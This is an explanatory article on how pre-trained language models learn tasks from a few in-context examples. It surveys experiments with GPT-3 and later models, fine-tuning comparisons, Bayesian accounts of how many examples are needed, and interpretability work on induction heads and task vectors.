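# In-Context Learning from a Few Examples: How a Pre-trained Language Model Takes On a Task, and How Many Examples It Needs

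## What does it mean to specialise a language model with a few examples?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to carry out a task from examples or instructions in its input, without any change to the model itself. For example, a user who wants to translate English words into French can type a few English–French pairs followed by a new English word, and the model will quite often continue with the French word. The method is convenient because a few lines of typing replace a training run. Theorists became interested because the ability appeared in models trained only to continue ordinary text, and it was not obvious why such training should produce it or how many examples a model should need.

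A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a sentence, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

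Developers set the weights by pre-training. They run the model over a vast body of text, 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, and compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the idealised limit, the model with the lowest average penalty gives each continuation exactly the probability it has in the human writing that the training text is drawn from, given everything before it. Real models fall short of this ideal, but much of the theory starts from it.

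A prompt, the text a user supplies, can greatly change a model's output probabilities without changing its weights, just as f(2) and f(3) can differ although f is the same function. Take the prompt "Albert Einstein was", an example from Jiao and colleagues. "German", "a physicist" and "wise" are all reasonable continuations, because the prompt doesn't show whether the user wants a nationality, a profession or a trait. If the user first writes that Nikola Tesla was an inventor, Isaac Newton a mathematician and Marie Curie a chemist, the profession becomes by far the most likely continuation. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) had used the same approach with nationalities in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability as the continuation of "Marie Curie was".

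Each input–output pair in such a prompt is a demonstration. A prompt with m demonstrations is "m-shot", and one with none is "zero-shot". The task that the pairs imply but the prompt never states, here "name the person's profession", is called the latent task and written θ in the theories. Researchers disagree about whether the pairs identify a task the model already learned in pre-training or teach it a new one.

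### GPT-3 and the first measurements

The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had already attempted tasks in this way but did poorly. It scored 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, while GPT-3 reached 29.9% with demonstrations. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 under three conditions. The zero-shot prompt contained an instruction in plain language, the one-shot prompt added one demonstration, and the few-shot prompt included as many demonstrations as would fit within the model's 2,048-token limit, typically 10 to 100.

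| Test (accuracy in %, GPT-3, 2020) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions, factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-3, but its uneven gains from demonstrations are still instructive. The demonstrations raised its score by seven points on TriviaQA and twenty-seven on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike those in GPT-3's pre-training data, which would give the demonstrations more to add.

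LAMBADA is closer to the Einstein case. The missing word is always the last in its sentence, but a model that merely continues text cannot tell that the sentence must end there, so it also assigns probability to other sensible continuations. Brown and colleagues recast the test as filling in a blank, and several demonstrations in that form showed that the answer was a single word. A single demonstration gave a lower score than none, and they suspect this is because models need several examples to recognise the pattern. However, the zero-shot prompts also had a different format, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

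### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the older way to specialise a pre-trained model, developers continue training the model on examples of one task, which changes its weights. Brown and colleagues say this usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Fine-tuning can work with far fewer, and on small tasks it can perform about as well as in-context learning.

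*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) directly compares putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on them. It tests Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with 494 million weights, on six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, naming a country's capital and adding seven to a number. Given a bare query with no instruction, the model scored 0.3%, usually because it copied the input. Zero-shot scores depend heavily on whether the prompt states the task in words, as GPT-3's did. Sixteen demonstrations in the prompt raised the score to 89.3% without changing any weights. Fine-tuning on the same sixteen pairs gave 86.5% and changed practically all 494 million weights. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, gave 87.9% and changed about 22 million.

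The methods have similar accuracy here but different side effects. When Skianis and Likas gave the fully fine-tuned model sixteen demonstrations of one of the other five tasks, its accuracy averaged 11 points below the original model's, with a wide spread between runs. Severe loss of this kind is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark for learning from supplied text, lists it among the risks that prompting avoids. The fine-tuned model also depended on the wording of its training pairs. It scored 24.7% across five new phrasings of the query, while the original model scored 79.9% with the demonstrations rephrased to match.

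Fine-tuning is lasting, and it reduces the computation needed for each later query because the model can perform its task without any examples. A prompt affects only the text it is part of, so the user must supply the demonstrations again for each new query, and the computer must process them again or reuse stored results. A fine-tuned model can still become unavailable if somebody else runs it. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, customers' fine-tuned models remain available only until the company retires the underlying models. OpenAI is also winding down its fine-tuning service, which is closed to new users.

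The same information can also have different effects in a prompt and in fine-tuning data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, always with the name first, and asked a Gemini 1.5 Flash model to pick the name that fitted a description. The model was almost never right after fine-tuning on the sentences, but nearly always right with the sentences in its prompt. The gap was smaller on other material, and fine-tuning also let the model reverse some facts when they formed part of a larger connected body of knowledge. These experiments tested facts to look up rather than demonstrations of a task, but they are a reason to be wary of treating a prompt as a temporary version of fine-tuning.

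### Learning curves and sample efficiency

A learning curve plots accuracy or error against the number of demonstrations. Brown and colleagues drew such curves for GPT-3 and smaller versions of it, and found that the curves were steeper for larger models. In the setting of Skianis and Likas, average accuracy was 42.4% with one demonstration, 77.7% with four, 85.1% with eight, 89.3% with sixteen and 89.6% with thirty-two. Most of the gain came between one and four demonstrations, and going from sixteen to thirty-two added only 0.3 percentage points.

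Sample efficiency is how few demonstrations a method needs to reach a given error. Here, it took eight demonstrations to get the error below 15%. With four examples, prompting reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for full fine-tuning and 77.3% for a very restricted form of fine-tuning. With thirty-two, full fine-tuning reached 90.5%, slightly ahead of prompting, and was still improving.

In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift from prompting to fine-tuning as the better method on harder material, 23 reasoning and language tasks from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard. With 30 examples, a mid-sized Gemma-2 model averaged 57.1% by prompting and 52.8% by fine-tuning. With about 150 examples available, prompting averaged 56.6% and fine-tuning 69.7%. At least on tasks like these, in-context learning uses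 the first examples efficiently but tends to level off as more become available.

When error stops falling as demonstrations are added, the remaining error may not come from uncertainty about the task. Even with sixteen demonstrations, the small Qwen model scored only 81% to 84% on the two arithmetic tasks, and a model may identify the task as "add seven" and still add badly. The shape of the error curve is also hard to predict. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) called the precise relationship between the number of demonstrations and performance unclear, and set out to derive it from the rules of probability.

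### Weighing one task against another

Theories of this kind treat the latent task as an unknown and each demonstration as evidence about it. Suppose a list of word pairs could come from only two tasks, "give the opposite" and "give any related word". The prior is the probability of each task before the prompt supplies any evidence. In this example it is 0.1 for opposites and 0.9 for related words, which might be the case if lists of opposites were rare in the pre-training text. The figures here are invented for easy arithmetic. The odds of opposites to related words are the ratio of these probabilities, 1 to 9.

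Now a demonstration arrives: "hot → cold". Under the opposites task an answer of this kind has probability 0.9. Under the related-word task it has probability 0.3, since people who say whatever comes to mind often say the opposite. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, 0.9/0.3 = 3: the example is three times as probable under one task as under the other. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the updated odds:

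posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the probability of each task given the evidence in the prompt. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives odds of 1 to 3, so the posterior for opposites is 0.25. If the demonstrations are independent given the task, each further pair multiplies the odds again.

| Demonstrations, all opposites | Odds, opposites to related words | Posterior of "opposites" | Probability that the next answer is an opposite |
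|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 : 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3 : 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 9 : 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The last column is an average of 0.9 and 0.3, weighted by the posterior. Xie and colleagues describe a language model's output in the same way. The probability of an answer is the average of its probabilities under each task, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt. They claim only that the model's output probabilities are roughly what this calculation would give, so the model need not contain a list of tasks.

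Demonstrations can contain mistakes. Under the opposites task, one answer in ten is a mistake by the writer, such as "hot → summer". That answer has probability 0.1 under opposites and 0.7 under related words, a likelihood ratio of one seventh. After three opposites and one mistake, the odds for the opposites task are 3 to 7, a posterior of 0.30, compared with 0.90 after four opposites.

To find the typical pace, take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that evidence adds up instead of multiplying, and average it over the answers that the true task produces. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and a rival Q, with the sum running over all possible examples x, it is

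D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

If opposites is the true task, the divergence is 0.9 × log 3 + 0.1 × log(1/7), or about 0.79 with natural logarithms. Each demonstration then adds 0.79 to the log odds on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. After ten demonstrations, nine of them opposites and one a slip, the odds are roughly 312 to 1 in favour of opposites, despite the unfavourable prior.

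The divergence is zero when both tasks give every example the same probability, and then no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Otherwise it is positive. Its size also depends on which task is the true one. If the writer wants related words, the average is 0.3 × log(1/3) + 0.7 × log 7, or about 1.03. The evidence then builds faster than when the writer wants opposites, because an answer like "summer" counts more heavily against the opposites task than an answer like "cold" counts against the related-words task.

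## Do examples select a task the model already knows, or teach a new one?

The calculation with opposites and related words assumed that the model already knew both tasks, so the demonstrations only had to show which one the writer meant. Some researchers think demonstrations mostly do this in practice. Others have shown that models can follow rules that contradict their pre-training or are unlikely to have appeared in it. A few demonstrations may be enough to choose between known tasks, but a model that has to work out a new rule should keep improving as it sees more.

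### Evidence for selection

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, described demonstrations as a way to locate a task GPT-3 had already learned. They began with translation. Ten pairs of French and English phrases contain far too little French to teach the language, so the vocabulary and grammar must already be in the weights. The pairs can only indicate that the user wants a translation. If that is right, a well-worded prompt with no demonstrations should work about as well.

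They tried this on French-to-English translation with two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. The scores are in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a machine translation's wording matches a human translation.

| Prompt (BLEU score) | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of Brown and colleagues, zero-shot | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Same wording, ten demonstrations | 25.1 | 27.9 |
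| Only the labels "French:" and "English:", zero-shot | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Same labels, one demonstration | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Same labels, ten demonstrations | 24.1 | 33.4 |

On Curie, the labels alone scored higher than ten demonstrations in the older wording, and adding ten demonstrations to the labels barely raised the score. Babbage did slightly better with ten demonstrations in the older wording than with the labels alone. Adding a single demonstration to the labels lowered both models' scores, because GPT-3 tended to treat the example and the new sentence as parts of one continuing story. These results cover only one task, and Brown and colleagues had reported a higher score, 38.3, for a 13-billion-weight model with 64 demonstrations. Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun that test within the limits of OpenAI's service. They showed that a low zero-shot score can come from poor wording, which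 is a weaker claim than that demonstrations teach nothing.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared prompts with correct labels to prompts with labels drawn at random from the possible ones, so that a glowing film review was as likely to be labelled "negative" as "positive". Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. They used 26 datasets, 16 of them classification tasks such as judging sentiment and 10 of them multiple-choice tests. They ran six models, from 774 million to 175 billion weights, each with two methods of scoring answers.

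With random labels, scores fell by between 0 and 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, so most of the benefit of having demonstrations remained. A model that learned the task from the pairs should have done very badly. Min and colleagues then altered other parts of the prompt to see what the models were relying on. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences from another collection of text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input, but made little difference when scoring was based on predicting the input from the label.

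These results are less surprising given that a demonstration's input and label words are evidence about the task, as is the pairing between them. Film reviews followed by the words "positive" and "negative" are much more probable under a sentiment task than under one that sorts reviews by genre, even if the labels are on the wrong reviews. Once the model has identified sentiment classification, it can use what it learned about sentiment in pre-training.

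The labels had some effect, however. When every label was wrong, the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification.

### Evidence for teaching

Consistently swapped labels, unlike random ones, carry information about which input goes with which label, and that information contradicts the ordinary meaning of the words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) used swapped labels to test whether models follow the prompt or their earlier knowledge. In six tasks with two possible answers, they gave models 16 demonstrations of each label and swapped a growing share of the labels, up to all of them. They still marked the models' answers against the original labels. When all the labels are swapped, a model that ignores the swap keeps its normal score, while a model that follows it perfectly falls as far below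 50% as it was above.

Swapping the labels barely changed the accuracy of small models, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them swapped. Reversing every one of its original answers would have given 9.7%, so it followed the swapped labels on most questions but not all. No version of GPT-3, even the largest, fell below about chance. GPT-3 was also the largest model that Min and colleagues had tested, so the two papers' results agree where they overlap, and the disagreement about how much labels matter comes partly from testing different models.

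Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" for negative reviews and "bar" for positive ones. The model can then answer correctly only by working out from the examples which word stands for which class. Large models lost very little accuracy compared with ordinary labels, and small models lost much more. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion weights scored near chance, while the version with 540 billion scored well above it.

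Their last test used almost nothing a model could recall. Each input was a list of 16 random integers between 1 and 1,000, and the label depended on whether a weighted sum of them exceeded a threshold. The prompt gave neither the weights nor the threshold. With 16 demonstrations per class, the largest model in OpenAI's Codex family scored 19 points above chance, and the smaller ones scored at most 9 points above. The test had only 100 questions, so the margin of error is roughly nine points either way, but a 19-point gap is too large to attribute to luck.

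Instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels but less likely to follow examples that contradicted the usual meaning of words. When the examples had swapped labels, the original PaLM's accuracy, scored against the usual labels, fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance.

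Text-davinci-002 and PaLM are now old models, but newer small models still have trouble with swapped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion weights each. The 8-billion-weight instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 averaged 69.5% over eight tasks with zero-shot prompts, 79.3% with eight correct demonstrations, and 52.8% with eight demonstrations whose labels were systematically swapped. With swapped labels, it gave the swapped answer about 52% of the time on two sets of film reviews, which is about chance, and only 21% of the time when sorting news stories by topic.

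Krishna Kumar concludes that prompting cannot redefine label words in models of this size. Part of his evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate is always zero because it counts only answers that match both the original label and the swapped label, which is impossible. His other figures do show that the models failed to adopt the new rule. However, his prompts kept an instruction to classify each review by its sentiment, which contradicted the swapped demonstrations, and they included at most eight demonstrations, while Wei and colleagues used 32. The prompts may therefore have given the models too little consistent evidence to settle on either rule.

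More demonstrations may not override the label preferences a model acquired in pre-training, at least for models of a slightly earlier generation. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compares ordinary and swapped labels in the open model families LLaMA and Falcon, using as many demonstrations as possible for each task and model. Performance was usually significantly worse with swapped labels, as one would expect if those preferences persist after many contrary examples.

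### Task recognition and task learning

If demonstrations can both select a known task and teach a new one, an experiment should be able to separate the two effects. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define *task recognition* as what a model can do without using the pairing of inputs and labels. A model relying only on task recognition would give the same answer if it saw the inputs and labels as two separate, unordered lists. *Task learning* is the ability to pick up a new mapping from the pairs.

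They compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. The first had correct labels, so both recognising a known task and learning a new one could help. The second had random labels, so only recognition could help. The third replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and left out any wording that might reveal the task. They also reassigned the symbols to classes at random for every prompt, because the models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

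Accuracy with random labels was above chance for every model family, and it hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. Accuracy with arbitrary symbols started lower, and it kept rising with more demonstrations only in large models. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the real labels. The rise was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

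If the examples only help the model recognize a task it already knows, accuracy should jump with the first few examples and then stay level, whereas if they teach it a new task, accuracy should start low and climb as examples are added. An ordinary prompt with correct labels mixes the two effects.

The symbols experiment may not measure the learning of a new task. A model that sees film reviews marked "@" and "#" may recognise sentiment, which it learned in pre-training, and need the demonstrations only to match each symbol to a sentiment. Pan and colleagues accept that this could count as an advanced form of recognition. The same objection applies to the swapped labels, where a model could classify the sentiment as usual and then reverse the answer. It applies much less to the random integers, although even there the model may have encountered the general idea of a weighted sum and a cut-off.

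Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked models' ability to recognize a known task and their ability to learn a new one during pre-training. They found that the two abilities compete, and that the stronger the competition, the worse the model's in-context learning. They then combined two small models, using adaptive weights to benefit from both abilities, and the pair outperformed a single model more than twice their combined size.

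### One calculation with two stages

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) shows how selection and learning could both result from the same updating rule. It replaces language with a simple numerical setting in which each task multiplies the input by some slope w and adds noise. The slopes come in clusters. For example, one group of tasks might have slopes near 1 and another slopes near −1. Lin and Lee then derive the best possible predictions for a model that knows these clusters from pre-training and sees m demonstrations of a new task.

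The demonstrations change two things. They change the probability of each cluster, just as they changed the odds of opposites against related words, and they move the centre of each cluster towards the slope that fits the demonstrations. If w_j is the original centre of cluster j, w* is the true slope and the inputs have an average square of 1, the new centre is

w̃_j = (w_j + mδw*) / (1 + mδ)

where δ is the variance of slopes within a cluster divided by the variance of the noise. The model predicts with the average of the new centres, weighted by the clusters' new probabilities.

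As an invented example, suppose the true slope is 0.8, the clusters are at 1 and −1, and δ is 0.01. Each demonstration multiplies the odds, so a few may be enough to rule out the cluster at −1. The model then predicts with a slope close to 1, which is 0.2 too high. This gap shrinks to 0.2/(1 + 0.01m) after m demonstrations, so it is still 0.18 after 10, 0.10 after 100 and 0.02 after 1,000. The error falls steeply in the first stage, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval, and gradually in the second, which they call task learning. If the model could only choose between the two centres, the error would stop at 0.2.

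Their model also explains why demonstrations sometimes make things worse at first. If the early demonstrations look like a different, well-known task, the model retrieves the wrong one, and the error rises until there is enough evidence to correct it. They call this *early ascent* and suggest that it explains why GPT-3 scored lower on LAMBADA with one demonstration than with none. They also produced something like it in GPT-3.5 with a prompt that gave an English question about the colour of an apple, its Korean translation, and then an English question about the colour of a banana. Instead of following the pattern and translating the second question, GPT-3.5 answered in Korean that bananas are yellow.

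A second prediction is that misleading labels should help at first, because they are enough for the model to retrieve a familiar task, and do harm later, because the model starts to fit the labels themselves. Lin and Lee tested GPT-4 on "biased +", a set of addition problems whose answers followed a consistent rule that differed from ordinary addition, and counted errors against both rules.

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
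|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error if the right answer is ordinary addition (%) | 75.0 | 36.2 | 33.9 | 49.3 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| Error if the right answer is "biased +" (%) | 100.0 | 98.3 | 95.9 | 60.5 | 24.4 | 16.8 |

After one or two demonstrations of a new rule, GPT-4 still mostly added in the ordinary way. Between two and eight demonstrations, it switched to the new rule. This is the clearest case of the two stages in one model, and it shows that the apparent direction of a learning curve can depend on how many demonstrations the experimenter tests.

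Lin and Lee extended the random-label test of Min and colleagues to more demonstrations, using models that accept longer prompts, and found that the error eventually rises. The flat curve that Pan and colleagues found may therefore be only the first part of a U-shaped one. Lin and Lee's theory makes strong simplifications. It treats tasks as straight lines through a cloud of points, which real tasks are not, and it assumes a perfectly trained predictor and demonstrations without mistakes.

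### Inside the network: induction heads

The experiments so far examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also study and change the calculations inside it. The models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2) for every token in the text and update these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, a head compares a "query" computed from that token with a "key" computed from that token and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies of that key's token's "value", a third vector that holds the content to pass on.

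*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, a type of attention head that copies from earlier in the text. If token A was followed by token B and A appears again, an induction head makes B more probable as the next token. This works even on a random sequence of tokens, because the head uses only the preceding text. Literal copying cannot solve a task like "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", because "dark" has no earlier match in the prompt. The paper also claims that in large models the same heads do a looser kind of matching, which accounts for much of in-context learning.

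*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output seems to encode the task as a whole, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the output of chosen heads with its average over many tasks, which removes whatever the heads contribute to the particular prompt. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten demonstrations in each prompt. A few heads belong to both groups, so they also ran the test with the overlap left out. In that test, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy a lot, and more in larger models.

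Part of the disagreement with the earlier work is over what to measure. The earlier researchers compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, which shows whether more context helps in general. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter more for that quantity in most models, while function-vector heads matter more for accuracy on demonstrated tasks. During pre-training, some heads changed from induction heads into function-vector heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying by induction heads is a step toward the more abstract mechanism.

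### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model condenses its demonstrations into a single vector that then replaces them. One of their tasks is to name the colour of a given fruit or vegetable.

1. The experimenters run the model on the demonstrations and an irrelevant query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
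2. At a middle layer, they save the vector that the model has computed for the last arrow. This is the *task vector*. They choose the layer in advance by trying each one on separate questions.
3. They start a new run with only "Corn →" as the prompt. Nothing in it shows that the user wants a colour.
4. When this run reaches the same layer, they overwrite the arrow's vector with the saved one.
5. The remaining layers finish as usual and produce the next token, which is "Yellow" if the transfer has worked.

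The irrelevant query ensures that the saved vector cannot contain the answer for corn. Leaving the demonstrations out of the second run prevents the later layers from attending to them. On 18 simple tasks and seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting. Without the inserted vector, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

The vector can also override demonstrations that are still in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA demonstrations of one task, such as naming the next letter of the alphabet, and inserted the vector of another, such as changing a letter to upper case. The model performed the inserted task on 77% of the queries. When they converted the vector for naming capital cities into the words it makes most probable, the top ten included "capital" and "cities", although neither word had appeared in the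 prompt.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a similar vector with a different method. They recorded each attention head's average output at the last token of few-shot prompts for a given task. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. A few heads produced most of the increase across tasks, and Todd and colleagues kept the 10 with the largest effect out of GPT-J's 448. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is its *function vector*. They added it to the last token's vector about a third of the way through the layers, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced that vector.

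| Accuracy (%), average of six tasks | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled demonstrations | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The scores include only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so 100% would mean that the function vector fully replaces them. In GPT-J, the vector recovers a little over half of the ten-demonstration performance on its own, and nearly all of it when the prompt also contains demonstrations with shuffled answers. The shuffled prompts presumably supply the format and the kind of word expected, which Min and colleagues found to account for much of the benefit of demonstrations. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of x, I usually",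 with a word in place of x, GPT-J produced the word's opposite 61% of the time with the function vector for opposites and never without it.

Inserting a function vector works in the early and middle layers but not in the late ones. Todd and colleagues take this to mean that the vector triggers a procedure that the later layers carry out. If so, a function vector for translating into French would not help a model that has not already learned French.

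### How the vectors form and where they fail

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how several demonstrations combine into one function vector, mainly in Google's small Gemma 2 model. For each demonstration, they recorded the vector produced when the last token could see only that demonstration and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors accounted, on average, for at least 87.5% of the variation in the full prompt's vector. The weights depended on a demonstration's position and were the same for all prompts in a batch. The summed vectors also had most of the full vector's effect when inserted into zero-shot prompts.

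This resembles Bayesian updating, in which each independent demonstration adds its own amount to the log odds. But the function-vector heads attend more to recent demonstrations, even though the order of independent demonstrations does not matter under Bayes' rule.

Wang and colleagues also mixed clear demonstrations with ambiguous ones that fitted two tasks. An ambiguous demonstration might fit both changing a character and copying the input, just as "sheep → sheep" fits both "give the plural" and "repeat the word". With two ambiguous demonstrations for every clear one, the heads gave more attention to the clear ones. This preference was weaker, but still present, when the experimenters stopped information from passing between demonstrations, so that the model could not compare them. It disappeared when they replaced the keys of the ambiguous demonstrations with those of clear ones, so at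 least part of the preference is already in how the model represents each demonstration.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector works like a single demonstration made by blending the originals. In a simplified transformer that they analyse mathematically, one demonstration gives the model only a rank-one matrix as its rule, which maps every input to a multiple of a single direction u. Such a matrix cannot in general swap two vectors. If it maps x to y and y back to x, both must be multiples of u. The matrix multiplies any vector along u by a fixed number λ, and applying it twice gives back x, so λ² = 1 and y is either x or −x.

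Dong and colleagues checked this on Llama with 7 billion weights, where the mathematics does not strictly apply. With ten demonstrations in the prompt, the model scored 100% both at changing letters to upper case and at changing them to lower case, while the task vector scored 91% and 99%. When the task was to switch each letter to the opposite case, ordinary prompting still scored 100%, but the task vector scored 55%. The vector usually produced the right letter, but the case was nearly random. Copying and giving opposites, which correspond to y = x and y = −x, were the exceptions they expected, and the vector scored 98% and 73% on them.

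In practice, however, a task vector can do better than a single demonstration. On a larger Llama model, a task vector in a zero-shot prompt averaged 72.3% over five groups of tasks, about the same as two ordinary demonstrations (72.9%) and well below four (81.5%). Inserting a separate vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt helped further, but with four demonstrations the gain over a single vector was about one point.

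*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform tasks in zero-shot prompts, even when the important heads were identified separately for each task. The extraction method may simply not suit Gemma 3, so this doesn't show that the models represent tasks in a completely different way, but results from GPT-J and Llama 2 may not hold for every later model. Where the vectors did work, they tended to be effective only when taken from particular tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if it clearly beats zero-shot prompting and comes close to ordinary few-shot prompting, so whether one has formed needs to be checked for each task and model.

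With hundreds of demonstrations, a model might instead find those similar to the query and reuse their answers, which is neither selecting a task nor learning a rule. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) reports that Bertsch and colleagues (2024) prevented demonstrations from exchanging information and concluded that most of the gain from very long prompts comes from this kind of retrieval. It adds that they tested only classification tasks and that the comparison may have favoured their restricted set-up, which had access to more demonstrations. Retrieval cannot fully explain how models handle simple tasks with few demonstrations, because the later layers in the task-vector experiments had no demonstrations to retrieve from.

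### What specialisation can mean

Reading a few demonstrations changes a model's temporary state, and that state makes its fixed weights compute one function in preference to others. The vector experiments cover almost only simple tasks with one-token answers, and for these a single vector often captures most of the state. The swapped-case experiment shows that even a task that is trivial for the model can need more than one vector. Hendel and colleagues doubt that one would be enough for harder tasks such as multi-step arithmetic.

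The abilities the model uses when it follows demonstrations come from pre-training. Demonstrations can connect those abilities in ways the training text probably never did, such as labeling a bad review "foo" or doing a biased version of addition. Whether this is selecting or learning depends partly on how finely we divide tasks. The arbitrary-label experiments show selection if "sort reviews by sentiment and use whatever labels the prompt gives" counts as one known task, and learning if every assignment of labels is a separate task. Lin and Lee's calculation doesn't depend on this choice, because it assigns some probability to an unlimited range of slopes, including ones that pre-training never contained exactly.

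Selecting a known task and teaching a new one differ in degree, and the difference shows up in how many demonstrations the model needs. A familiar task with its usual labels may need only a few, or just a better-worded prompt. A task to which the model assigns a low probability needs more, and the early ones may even point it towards the wrong task, as happened with GPT-4 on biased addition. Eight demonstrations were too few for the smaller models to follow swapped labels, and it is unclear whether any number that fits in the prompt would be enough.

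## If the model infers the task, how many examples should it need?

If the examples in a prompt are evidence about a latent task, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of how many a model should need. The number depends on how rare the task was in the pre-training text and on how clearly each example distinguishes it from the most similar alternative task. Rarity raises the number surprisingly little, and a task a thousand times rarer may need only five more examples. But the estimate describes an ideal predictor, and a string of separate examples doesn't look like the ordinary text a model is pre-trained on. Most of the mathematical work on the subject deals with that mismatch.

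### Text as a mixture of tasks

The theories start from a simplified model of how text is written. Each document's writer picks a latent task θ, with some tasks picked more often than others, and then writes text that fits it. "Task" is meant broadly and could be writing a biography, listing opposites or translating a menu. The document may not name its task, so a language model has to infer it from the words so far to predict the rest well.

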